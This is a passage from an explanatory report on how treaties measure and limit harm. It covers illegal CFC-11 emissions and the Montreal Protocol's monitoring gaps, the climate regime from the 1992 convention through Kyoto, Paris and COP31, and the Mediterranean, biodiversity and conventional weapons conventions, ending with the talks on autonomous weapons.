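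China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal production sites and announced stricter enforcement. EIA reported that the country's plastics processing association also started a campaign urging companies to boycott illegal foam ingredients. The inspectors found much less CFC-11 production than the atmospheric measurements implied. They may have missed most of the producers, or arrived after many had stopped.

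In November 2018, the parties to the Montreal Protocol called for rapid action against the emissions and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate the causes.

### The decline in 2019

Emissions fell almost as soon as the problem became public. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes to 52,000 ± 10,000, close to the 2008–2012 average. By early 2020, the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1 per cent a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The hemispheric gap narrowed, and the pattern at Mauna Loa disappeared in autumn 2019.

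In eastern China, CFC-11 emissions fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. This drop accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline, so other regions probably contributed too. The decline happened before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause it.

Enforcement is the most likely explanation for the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but the timing suggests that other causes contributed. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 with it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China had been higher than expected after 2013, and they fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-11 production was therefore probably declining by 2017 and 2018, and some of that decline may have come before the NOAA paper. The paper's lead author had described the odd trend at scientific conferences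 in 2016, so there was some warning before publication.

The amount of illegal CFC-11 still trapped in foam is much less certain. If a quarter of the gas escapes during foam making, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year would imply 52,000 tonnes of production, with 39,000 tonnes left in walls and refrigerators. Loss rates vary with the type of foam and how it is made. Estimates of unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, and estimates of how much this production had added to the bank of CFC-11 stored in products by 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The trapped gas will leak out for decades, though scientists do not expect it to delay the ozone layer's recovery by much.

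EIA (2021) told the parties that the scale of the emissions called for a full review of the protocol's monitoring, reporting and verification. The first published finding had come five years after emissions began to rise.

### Gaps in the monitoring network

Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the illegal producers. Had the factories been in southern Africa or much of South America, scientists would have noticed the global rise but would have struggled to trace it. In 2022 the parties decided to identify the gaps in monitoring coverage, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

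By November 2025 a committee of experts had proposed ten locations for new stations, each of which could sample air from roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres around. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* gives priority to five regions:

- southern Asia
- South-East Asia
- southern Africa
- the Middle East
- central and southern South America

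The experts recommend starting cheaply, with local staff filling flasks with air twice a week for about six months and sending them to an existing laboratory. If the site proved suitable, they would take samples more often, and the station might later get its own instruments. A pilot project on Bhola Island in Bangladesh found that customs and transport problems can delay samples. Local pollution also interfered with some of the readings, and in some seasons the wind brought little regional pollution. The team concluded that reliable emission estimates require two years of measurements.

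Five years of work at one station would cost between 1.1 and 2.4 million dollars with instruments on site, or between 0.5 and 1.4 million with daily flask samples. The secretariat estimates that ten stations, four of them with their own instruments, would cost 10 to 25 million. Even 25 million is less than 4 per cent of the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029.

So far the parties have committed very little of this. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*, from November 2025, set aside 100,000 dollars to evaluate sites and prepare possible next steps in 2026, and asked the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to consider paying for pilot projects. A European Union grant of 4.5 million euros was still pending at the time. The Kigali talks in November 2026 covered who would run the stations, pay for them, share the data and bear any liability, but ended without a decision. Some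 governments may also hesitate to host equipment that could expose their own industries.

Air measurements of other gases still do not match governments' reports. Air samples from two sites in eastern China imply emissions of 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. These emissions do not prove a breach, because the protocol's exemption for chemical ingredients also covers carbon tetrachloride. The same mismatch exists for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. In Kigali the parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged governments to share emission estimates based on air measurements. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat describes this sharing as voluntary.

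## The climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Air sampling could expose illegal CFC-11 because the gas has no natural source. Carbon dioxide is much harder to trace to a country because plants, soils and the sea release and absorb many times more of it than people emit. The air record that Charles Keeling began at Mauna Loa in 1958 shows how fast the global total is rising, but is much less useful for identifying who is responsible. A tonne of carbon dioxide also has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so no country could blame a particular share of the damage on a neighbour, the way Norway did with British sulphur.

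Governments therefore built the climate regime mainly on reporting. They later added binding limits for rich countries, and then let those limits lapse.

### What the 1992 convention required

The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990. Delegates from over 150 states held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, and binding targets were among the most disputed subjects, according to *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* (1995). The European Community wanted rich countries to hold their carbon dioxide emissions at the 1990 level by 2000, but the United States refused to accept a binding target.

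The convention entered into force on 21 March 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify the level. Article 4 obliges every party to publish an inventory of its emissions and a programme of measures, and to report on both to the conference of the parties in a "national communication". Industrial countries had to submit their first within six months, and developing countries within three years. The richer states promised to pay the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reporting.

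Industrial countries also accepted an aim for their emissions, but its wording kept it from binding them. In the convention text reprinted in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994), one paragraph of article 4 recognises that returning to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help, without specifying those levels. The next paragraph requires governments to report their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but sets no date for the return. The European Community combined the two paragraphs in the preamble to its own decision, describing the aim as a return to 1990 levels by the end of the decade.

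### How an inventory works

Officials calculate a greenhouse gas inventory in the same way as the sulphur inventories behind EMEP, but they also apply a warming weight to each gas, as the Kigali Amendment does for HFCs:

emissions = activity × emission factor × warming weight

Suppose a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal a year and keeps 5 million cattle, which produce methane as they digest food. Each tonne of coal contains 25.8 gigajoules of energy, so burning the coal releases 258 million gigajoules a year.

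| Source | Activity | Emission factor | Gas emitted | Weight | Carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 258 million gigajoules | 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule | 24.4 million tonnes | 1 | 24.4 million tonnes |
| Cattle | 5 million animals | 60 kg of methane per animal | 0.3 million tonnes | 28 | 8.4 million tonnes |
| Total | | | | | 32.8 million tonnes |

The coal figure is fairly reliable, because governments tax and trade fuel and nearly all the carbon in it leaves the chimney. If it is accurate to within 5 per cent, the possible error is 1.2 million tonnes. The methane factor depends on breed and diet and could easily be wrong by 40 per cent, which would put the estimate off by 3.4 million tonnes. Methane therefore adds more uncertainty to the total, even though it is the smaller source. Forests and soils are harder still to measure, because officials have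 to estimate the carbon absorbed as well as the carbon released.

Industrial countries report their emissions every year, and experts from other countries review the reports. The convention's secretariat first checks that the tables are complete and compares each country's emission factors with those of similar countries. The reviewers then look for anything unusual. If one country's methane factor were half its neighbour's, they would ask for the studies behind it and recommend a correction if the answer was unconvincing. They usually work from documents and occasionally visit the country's statisticians. They check whether the government followed the agreed method, but they do not inspect power stations or count cattle.

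Developing countries reported much less often. During the convention's first two decades, China, now the largest emitter, published emissions inventories covering only two years, 1994 and 2005. So the shared measurements that later limits were supposed to rest on covered only rich countries well.

### From Berlin to Kyoto

At their first meeting, held in Berlin in March and April 1995, the parties had to review whether the rich countries' commitments under the convention were adequate. Judging by national reports, many industrial countries already seemed likely to miss the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the convention set no aim for later years. The parties agreed to negotiate targets and timetables for industrial countries, with possible dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* notes that they also ruled out new commitments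 for developing countries.

This decision became known as the Berlin Mandate. The next three decisions listed in UNFCCC (1995) concern national reports and calculation methods, so governments were still settling how to measure emissions when they began negotiating limits. Reporting may have helped bring about the negotiations by showing that a voluntary aim was not working. But the treaty already provided for the review, and most of the countries that wanted limits in 1995 had also wanted them in 1992.

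In July 1996 the Ad Hoc Group on the Berlin Mandate (1996) held round tables in Geneva on "quantified" objectives, and the United States announced that it would accept binding targets. American business groups campaigned against such targets. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Berlin Mandate had already ruled out such commitments.

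Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Industrial countries accepted individual targets for their emissions of six gases. Together, the targets came to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Community promised a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent. Negotiators reached these numbers by bargaining, with no equivalent of the RAINS model to work out what each country should do, although they needed the inventories to define a percentage of 1990 emissions.

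### Kyoto's accounts and penalties

The protocol turned each target into an allowance for the five years. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6 per cent cut. Its allowance would be 5 × 94 million, or 470 million, units of one tonne each. If it emitted 98 million tonnes a year, or 490 million in total, it would need 20 million more units. It could buy them from a country with units to spare, or pay for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, for example, a company could earn credits by capturing methane from a landfill in Brazil.

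Trading made the inventories financially important, because a country that understated its emissions could sell units it did not really have. The protocol therefore gave reviewers more power than they had under the convention. If a government refused to correct a faulty estimate, the review team could calculate a replacement that erred against the country's interest.

A compliance committee dealt with breaches through two branches, one that gave advice and one that could impose penalties. A country that exceeded its allowance and failed to buy enough units had to make up the shortage, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. In the example, a country short by 20 million tonnes would have had to make up 26 million units. It would also have lost the right to sell units and had to produce a plan for returning to compliance.

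The enforcement branch's best-known rulings concerned measurement. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for compiling its emissions inventory was inadequate, and lifted the suspension later that year after Greece improved the system. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost their trading rights over similar failings and then regained them. These countries wanted access to the market and could fix the problem fairly cheaply. A government facing an expensive emissions target could instead avoid the penalty for missing it by leaving the protocol.

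### American refusal and Canadian withdrawal

The protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions and Russia for about 17 per cent. The remaining countries could reach only 47 per cent without them, so the US rejection gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

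Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but did little to meet its target of cutting emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the enforcement branch could judge whether Canada had missed its target.

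Scott Barrett argued in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol did little to deter countries from staying out or breaking their promises. It lacked trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's, so Canada could leave without losing its export markets.

### Studies of Kyoto's effect

The countries that stayed in the Protocol complied, at least on paper. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, examined the final accounts of 36 countries. Only nine emitted more than their allowances: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. All nine bought or earned enough units to make up the difference.

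As a group, the countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but this is weak evidence of their efforts. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of the surplus to "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industries had collapsed before the protocol existed. They also estimate that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus by 1 billion tonnes. The group would still comply if either figure were subtracted from the surplus, but not if both were.

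Other researchers have tried to isolate the protocol's effect. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared 40 countries with and without targets, using average emissions for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. As with the sulphur protocols, the countries that joined may already have differed from the rest, so they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target. Governments that join one international institution often join others, and a war crimes court should not affect emissions directly. Using this method, they found that Kyoto had reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

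They also counted the emissions behind imported goods. Suppose a country emits 100 units at home and its net imports account for another 10, so its carbon footprint is 110. If it cuts domestic emissions to 93 but emissions from its net imports rise to 17, the footprint is still 110. The researchers found roughly this pattern. The published version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), reports that the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points and concludes that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

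This method has a weakness, because joining the court might reflect a general political outlook that also leads a government to cut emissions. Most of the countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, China's first full year in the World Trade Organization, so some of the growth in imported emissions might have happened without any climate treaty. The data also end in 2007, a year before the binding limits began to apply.

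Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the 7 per cent effect is an illusion. Emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before Kyoto, so simply comparing the two groups attributes to the protocol a difference that already existed. They built a "synthetic" version of each of 15 major Western countries from a weighted mix of places without targets. For example, if a mix of 70 per cent of one American state and 30 per cent of another closely matched a country's emissions before the protocol, the mix's later emissions could show how the country's emissions would have developed without the protocol.

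Almer and Winkler found no significant and lasting effect of the Kyoto Protocol in any of the 15 countries, whether they dated its start to adoption, ratification or entry into force. The same method detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland, so it could pick up a large change. The published article, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, describes the result slightly more cautiously as "very little evidence" of a reduction.

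*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a related method and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that industrial countries' emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the protocol. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun says that the world would have been worse off without Kyoto, even though its targets were not ambitious enough. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Maamoun estimated an average across many countries, and a reduction of a few per cent is easier to detect in an average than in one country's emissions.

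Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, report a larger effect, about 9 per cent, using a method that allows for countries ratifying in different years. But they count every country that ratified, including China, which had no target, so their estimate does not isolate the effect of binding limits. They also wrongly state that all countries ratified the protocol, which the United States never did.

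The better evidence is consistent with the Kyoto Protocol having produced either a small cut in some countries' domestic emissions or no cut. There is no good evidence that it lowered global emissions.

### Copenhagen and the return to voluntary targets

By the time Kyoto's limits applied, they covered a shrinking share of global emissions. China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto. China and India would not accept binding limits, and the US Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that exempted them. A group of leaders drafted a short accord in which each country would list its own promises. Several governments objected to how the group had drafted it, and the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

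The parties adopted most of its substance in Cancún a year later, along with more frequent reporting for rich and developing countries. Kyoto continued alongside it with fewer members. Under the Doha Amendment of 2012, the remaining countries promised to keep emissions 18 per cent below the 1990 level from 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia took no new targets. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, and nobody has negotiated a third period.

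The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made the approach of listing national promises permanent. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level and to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Each party writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement is a treaty, but only some of what it asks for is compulsory:

| Action | Legally binding? |
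|---|---|
| Submit a new plan every five years | Yes |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan | Yes |
| Report emissions and progress | Yes, with some leeway for developing countries |
| Set the target at a particular level | No |
| Achieve the target | No |

The drafters chose these verbs carefully. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that one sentence said rich countries "shall" set targets covering their whole economies. A binding duty might have required Senate approval, so the secretariat changed "shall" to "should", treating it as a typing error, before the agreement was adopted. The United States could then join by presidential decision.

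### The transparency framework

The Paris Agreement replaced the separate reporting systems for rich and developing countries with one, the enhanced transparency framework. Every party must submit a biennial transparency report containing its emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress on its plan. Rich countries must also report the money and technology they provide to others. Developing countries that lack the capacity can report less often or in less detail, but have to explain why. The poorest countries and small island states can report when they choose.

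Under the Paris Agreement, foreign experts review each government's report and identify where it falls short of the rules. The government then answers questions from other parties in a public session. Reviewers may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough, and the agreement requires the process to be "non-punitive".

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit a plan or a compulsory report, but not because a party has missed its emissions target. Under Kyoto, the corresponding body could penalise both bad reporting and excess emissions.

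The first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. Fewer than half of the parties met the deadline, but more than a hundred had submitted reports by late 2025. China's report contained inventories for 2020 and 2021, far more recent than most of its earlier ones. The first public question sessions took place in Bonn in June 2025. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026.

Governments have been late with their plans as well. New ones were due in February 2025, but by October 2026 only about two-thirds of countries had submitted them.

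### The United States leaves

The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect on 27 January 2026. By then the government had also announced that it would leave the 1992 convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for that exit.

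Leaving the Paris Agreement freed the United States from submitting plans and transparency reports. Leaving the convention will also end its treaty duty to publish an inventory. It had already missed the deadline for its annual inventory in April 2025, while still a party to both treaties. Officials had finished the document, and an environmental group obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published it.

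A state that withdraws from the climate treaties still has some legal duties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The court found that customary international law obliges all states, including those outside the treaties, to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its obligations may have to end the breach and, in some circumstances, pay compensation.

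The court also read the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. It held that parties are not completely free to decide what their plans contain, because the plans must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the agreement's temperature goal. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court did not set a numerical target for any of them. Its reasoning gives campaigners and other governments grounds to challenge a very weak plan, but they would still have to prove how much a particular country was required to contribute.

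### Emissions and negotiations in late 2026

UNEP compares countries' promises with the Paris Agreement's goals every year. World emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to its latest assessment, excerpted on the climate blog Desdemona Despair (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). UNEP concludes that the world can no longer avoid a long period above 1.5°C. It now measures promises against a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

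| | Change needed from 2025 | Change if countries carry out their plans |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −18% | −5% to −8% |
| By 2035 | −45% | −11% to −15% |

Even with the plans that depend on foreign help, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes too high. Against the scenario UNEP used a year earlier, the gap would be 25 billion tonnes, so part of the apparent improvement comes from a more lenient comparison. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the promises would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century. UNEP estimates 2.8°C under current policies.

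The latest conference of the parties, COP31, was held in Antalya, Turkey, from 9 to 22 November 2026, ending two days late and without an overall agreement. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes as lacking clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, blame the European Union for insisting on language on fossil fuels. They note that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance.

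Governments settled 36 other items but failed to agree on guidance for what national plans should contain, or on reforming how they take decisions. The parties to the climate convention have never adopted a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined governments can block a text that most countries support. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten an existing limit if consensus fails.

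### Did reporting replace limits?

A critic could say that reporting became a substitute for limits. Governments have spent three decades refining inventories, and each new agreement has improved reporting more than it has constrained emissions. Reporting was expected to lead to binding limits, but the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits and the Paris Agreement that followed made only the procedures compulsory. A government can submit every document on time, take part in every review and still let its emissions rise. Reporting also takes up some of the limited time of officials and diplomats, and it lets politicians show activity without imposing costs on voters.

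This criticism holds only if governments would have accepted limits without the easier option. The events before Paris suggest that the largest emitters would not have. The United States rejected Kyoto when binding limits were the main offer, Canada left when its limit became expensive, and China and India refused to take one on at Copenhagen, all for reasons other than reporting.

On a more favourable account, reporting kept governments cooperating after the limits had failed. Countries with no Kyoto target now publish plans and inventories, and other governments can question them in public. The data have also supported binding limits at home. The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps emissions from power stations and factories under European law and requires each operator to measure and report its emissions. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced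 emissions, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

It is hard to say how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and falling prices would have encouraged countries to build them anyway. National reports may help a willing government plan its cuts and defend them at home, but they have done little to persuade governments that don't want to make cuts. The American withdrawal counts against the favourable account, because the United States left even though the agreement let it choose its own target and imposed no penalty for missing it.

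## Framework conventions on the Mediterranean, biodiversity and conventional weapons

People who argue that shared measurement leads to limits usually point to acid rain and ozone. These cases are famous largely because they produced limits, so relying on them overstates how often the method works. Villalobos and Maas, who support a framework convention for AI, warn that many earlier ones have been ineffective. Research on treaties has a similar slant. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, notes that scholars have studied the negotiation of environmental treaties extensively but paid little attention to whether the treaties work once in force.

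The conventions on Mediterranean pollution, biodiversity and conventional weapons are a useful check because their histories are much less tidy than those of acid rain and ozone, though they are not a random sample either. This section covers what governments measured in each case, what limits followed, and what changed.

### Scientists and pollution in the Mediterranean

In February 1975 sixteen governments adopted an action plan for the Mediterranean under UNEP. The plan's monitoring programme, MED POL, began the same year. More than eighty laboratories took part, and UNEP supplied instruments and training to those that lacked them, mostly on the southern and eastern shores. Staff at the participating laboratories measured metals and pesticides in fish and mussels, oil in seawater, and bacteria from sewage near beaches.

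Governments adopted the framework convention in Barcelona a year later, along with two protocols. One banned ships and aircraft from dumping certain dangerous substances, including mercury, and the other dealt with cooperation after oil spills. A state could join the convention only if it also joined at least one protocol. The Mediterranean regime therefore had a binding limit almost from the start, before MED POL had produced many results. Dumping was fairly easy to ban because it caused little of the region's pollution.

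UNEP organised a separate study of what rivers, cities and factories were putting into the Mediterranean. Many governments could not or would not provide figures for their industries, so the experts estimated them from population and production. They attributed more than 80 per cent of the sea's pollution to sources on land.

The protocol on pollution from land followed in May 1980 and entered into force in 1983. It required parties to eliminate pollution from one list of substances, including mercury, cadmium and some pesticides, and to strictly limit pollution from another, including zinc, lead and detergents. But it left figures and deadlines for the parties to agree on later. In 1987, for example, they capped mercury at 50 micrograms per litre of waste water.

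In *Do regimes matter?*, Peter Haas (1989) argues that scientists were the main reason governments went this far. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a view of what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In his account, the action plan strengthened this network, and its members then steered their governments towards new goals. UNEP's contracts gave marine scientists equipment, status and contacts abroad. Governments turned to them when they needed advice on pollution, and some of the scientists took posts in the new environment ministries.

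Haas found that governments in which the network was well established generally did more to control pollution than those in which it was weak. Algeria is one of his main examples. In the early 1970s its president said he opposed environmental protection if it meant less bread for Algerians, but Algeria joined the protocol on land-based pollution in 1983, after Algerian scientists had gained influence over policy.

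If Haas is right, MED POL mattered less for its data than for the people it trained and employed. That route from measurement to limits would differ from the one in the acid rain case, where negotiators calculated national cuts from EMEP's tables. It is also harder to prove, because a government that has already decided to take pollution seriously will hire marine scientists, so their presence may be a result of the change in policy. Many countries also set up environment ministries in the 1970s, including countries nowhere near the Mediterranean.

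Haas was mainly explaining why governments adopted new policies, which leaves open whether the sea became cleaner. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett examined whether the theory also explains how the regime operated afterwards, partly by attempting a statistical analysis of MED POL's data. Laboratories submitted results irregularly, and coverage of the southern and eastern shores was poor, so it is hard to establish a trend for the whole sea.

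In 1985 the parties to the Barcelona Convention set a ten-year goal of building sewage treatment plants for every coastal city with more than 100,000 people. Several large cities, including Beirut, missed the deadline. A 2004 MED POL survey of 601 coastal towns and cities with more than 10,000 people found that 69 per cent had a working plant and 21 per cent had none. The rest had plants under construction or out of order. This was real progress, but a 1991 directive also required European Union members to treat their sewage. The EU could enforce that directive in court, while the Barcelona Convention had no comparable means of enforcement.

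The parties strengthened the land-based protocol in 1996, but the new version did not enter into force until 2008. It lets them adopt regional plans with measures and timetables, which bind every party that does not object. They adopted the first of these plans in 2009, 34 years after MED POL began.

### Biodiversity and the missing limit on habitat loss

The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature in June 1992, at the same Rio summit as the climate convention, and entered into force in December 1993. It aims to conserve nature, use it sustainably, and share fairly the benefits from genetic resources, such as a drug that a company develops from a wild plant. Nearly every state has joined, but the United States signed and never ratified.

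Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity must identify and monitor the species and ecosystems that are important for conservation, write a national strategy and report on what they have done. Many of these duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". The first national reports, due in 1998, mostly described laws, projects and protected areas, and governments had no common unit for adding up their biodiversity losses.

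Biodiversity loss has no obvious common unit. Suppose Country A clears 10,000 hectares of forest whose species are all common elsewhere, and Country B drains a 500-hectare marsh that contains the last population of a frog species. Country A has done twenty times as much damage measured by area, but only Country B has caused an extinction. The harm from a tonne of sulphur also varies from place to place, but negotiators could use critical loads as an agreed way to compare places.

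The convention has nevertheless produced two main protocols, neither of which limits habitat loss:

| | Cartagena Protocol | Nagoya Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | January 2000 | October 2010 |
| Entry into force | September 2003 | October 2014 |
| Subject | Trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds | Access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them |
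| Main rule | An exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment | A user needs the providing country's consent, where that country requires it, and must agree terms for sharing benefits |

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a company that wants to send a new modified maize seed to another country for planting must first notify that country's government. The government assesses the risk and should decide within 270 days whether to allow the import. It can refuse even when the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Shipments for food or animal feed, which make up most of the trade, go through a simpler procedure because the exporting countries insisted on it. Several of the largest exporters, including the United States, Argentina and Canada, never joined the protocol.

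Both protocols govern transactions. A seed shipment crosses a border, or a plant sample passes from one country to a company in another, so there is an identifiable moment when a government can ask for consent. Many developing countries were also determined supporters of both protocols. They wanted to be able to refuse modified seeds and to share the profits that foreign companies made from their plants and animals. They had already secured a basis for both demands in the 1992 text, which required the parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms and recognised each state's authority over access to its genetic resources.

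Habitat loss usually happens inside one country, when people clear land for farms, roads, mines or towns. An international limit would restrict how a government uses its own territory, and much of the cost would fall on poorer countries with large remaining forests. At Rio these countries, with Malaysia among the most outspoken, had already resisted a binding treaty on forests. Clearing a forest also harms neighbouring countries less obviously than British sulphur harmed Norway, so fewer governments had strong reason to demand a limit.

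Poor measurement is therefore only part of the explanation, because governments can measure some kinds of habitat loss very well. Brazil has mapped the clearing of its Amazon forest by satellite every year since 1988. From 2004 it combined faster satellite alerts with police raids, fines and new protected areas, and annual clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres that year to about 4,600 in 2012. High soya and beef prices had encouraged clearing before 2004, and a later drop in prices accounts for some of the decline, but the satellites plainly helped the government enforce its own law. They did not lead to an international limit on deforestation, and neither the Cartagena Protocol nor the Nagoya Protocol grew out of biodiversity monitoring.

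The parties to the biodiversity convention set collective targets instead of limits. In 2010 they adopted twenty targets for 2020, including one to at least halve the rate of habitat loss, and asked each government to write its own national targets. The convention's secretariat reported in September 2020 that the world had fully met none of the twenty and partly met six. Protected areas had grown, and deforestation had slowed by about a third, but other habitats were still shrinking.

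The national reports were more positive, with governments judging that they would meet more than a third of their own targets. But fewer than a quarter of the national targets matched the global ones well in scope and ambition, so a government could meet its own targets even as the world missed the global ones. In 2022 the parties replaced the old targets with 23 for 2030, including protection for 30 per cent of land and sea, and agreed on a common set of indicators for reporting progress. The new targets still do not bind any individual country to a figure.

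### A ban on blinding lasers without monitoring

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in October 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework convention with its rules in protocols, but it did not begin with measurement. It started with three protocols, and a state had to accept at least two to join. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists the five that now exist, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars.

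Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the blinding laser protocol most often, because governments adopted it before armies had used such lasers on any scale. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined how a portable laser could destroy a soldier's retina from a long distance, and found that doctors could do little to treat the injury. The meetings produced a shared assessment of likely harm, but no one set up a system to count the weapons or monitor their use.

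The United States at first opposed a ban because it was developing its own laser systems. Human Rights Watch published details of those programmes in 1995. That same year a Chinese company offered a blinding laser for sale at an arms fair, so American soldiers might now face such weapons too. In September 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, and governments adopted the protocol in Vienna the following month.

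The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not making them. Lasers for measuring distance or disabling an enemy's cameras remain legal, even if they sometimes blind people. The protocol has no inspections, and telling a prohibited laser from a legal one may require knowing what its designers intended. States still seem to have complied, as no war since has involved widespread deliberate blinding by laser. The weapon's limited military value may explain this as much as the law does, since armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier and did not want their own troops blinded in return.

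### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. At their 2021 review conference they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

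In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite mandate. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) quotes it as formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments could thus work on the contents of an instrument without first agreeing that it would be a treaty. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly asked them to complete these elements "with a view to future negotiations". At the start of the experts' session in March 2026, the campaign group WILPF counted just over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by the end of that week it counted more than 70.

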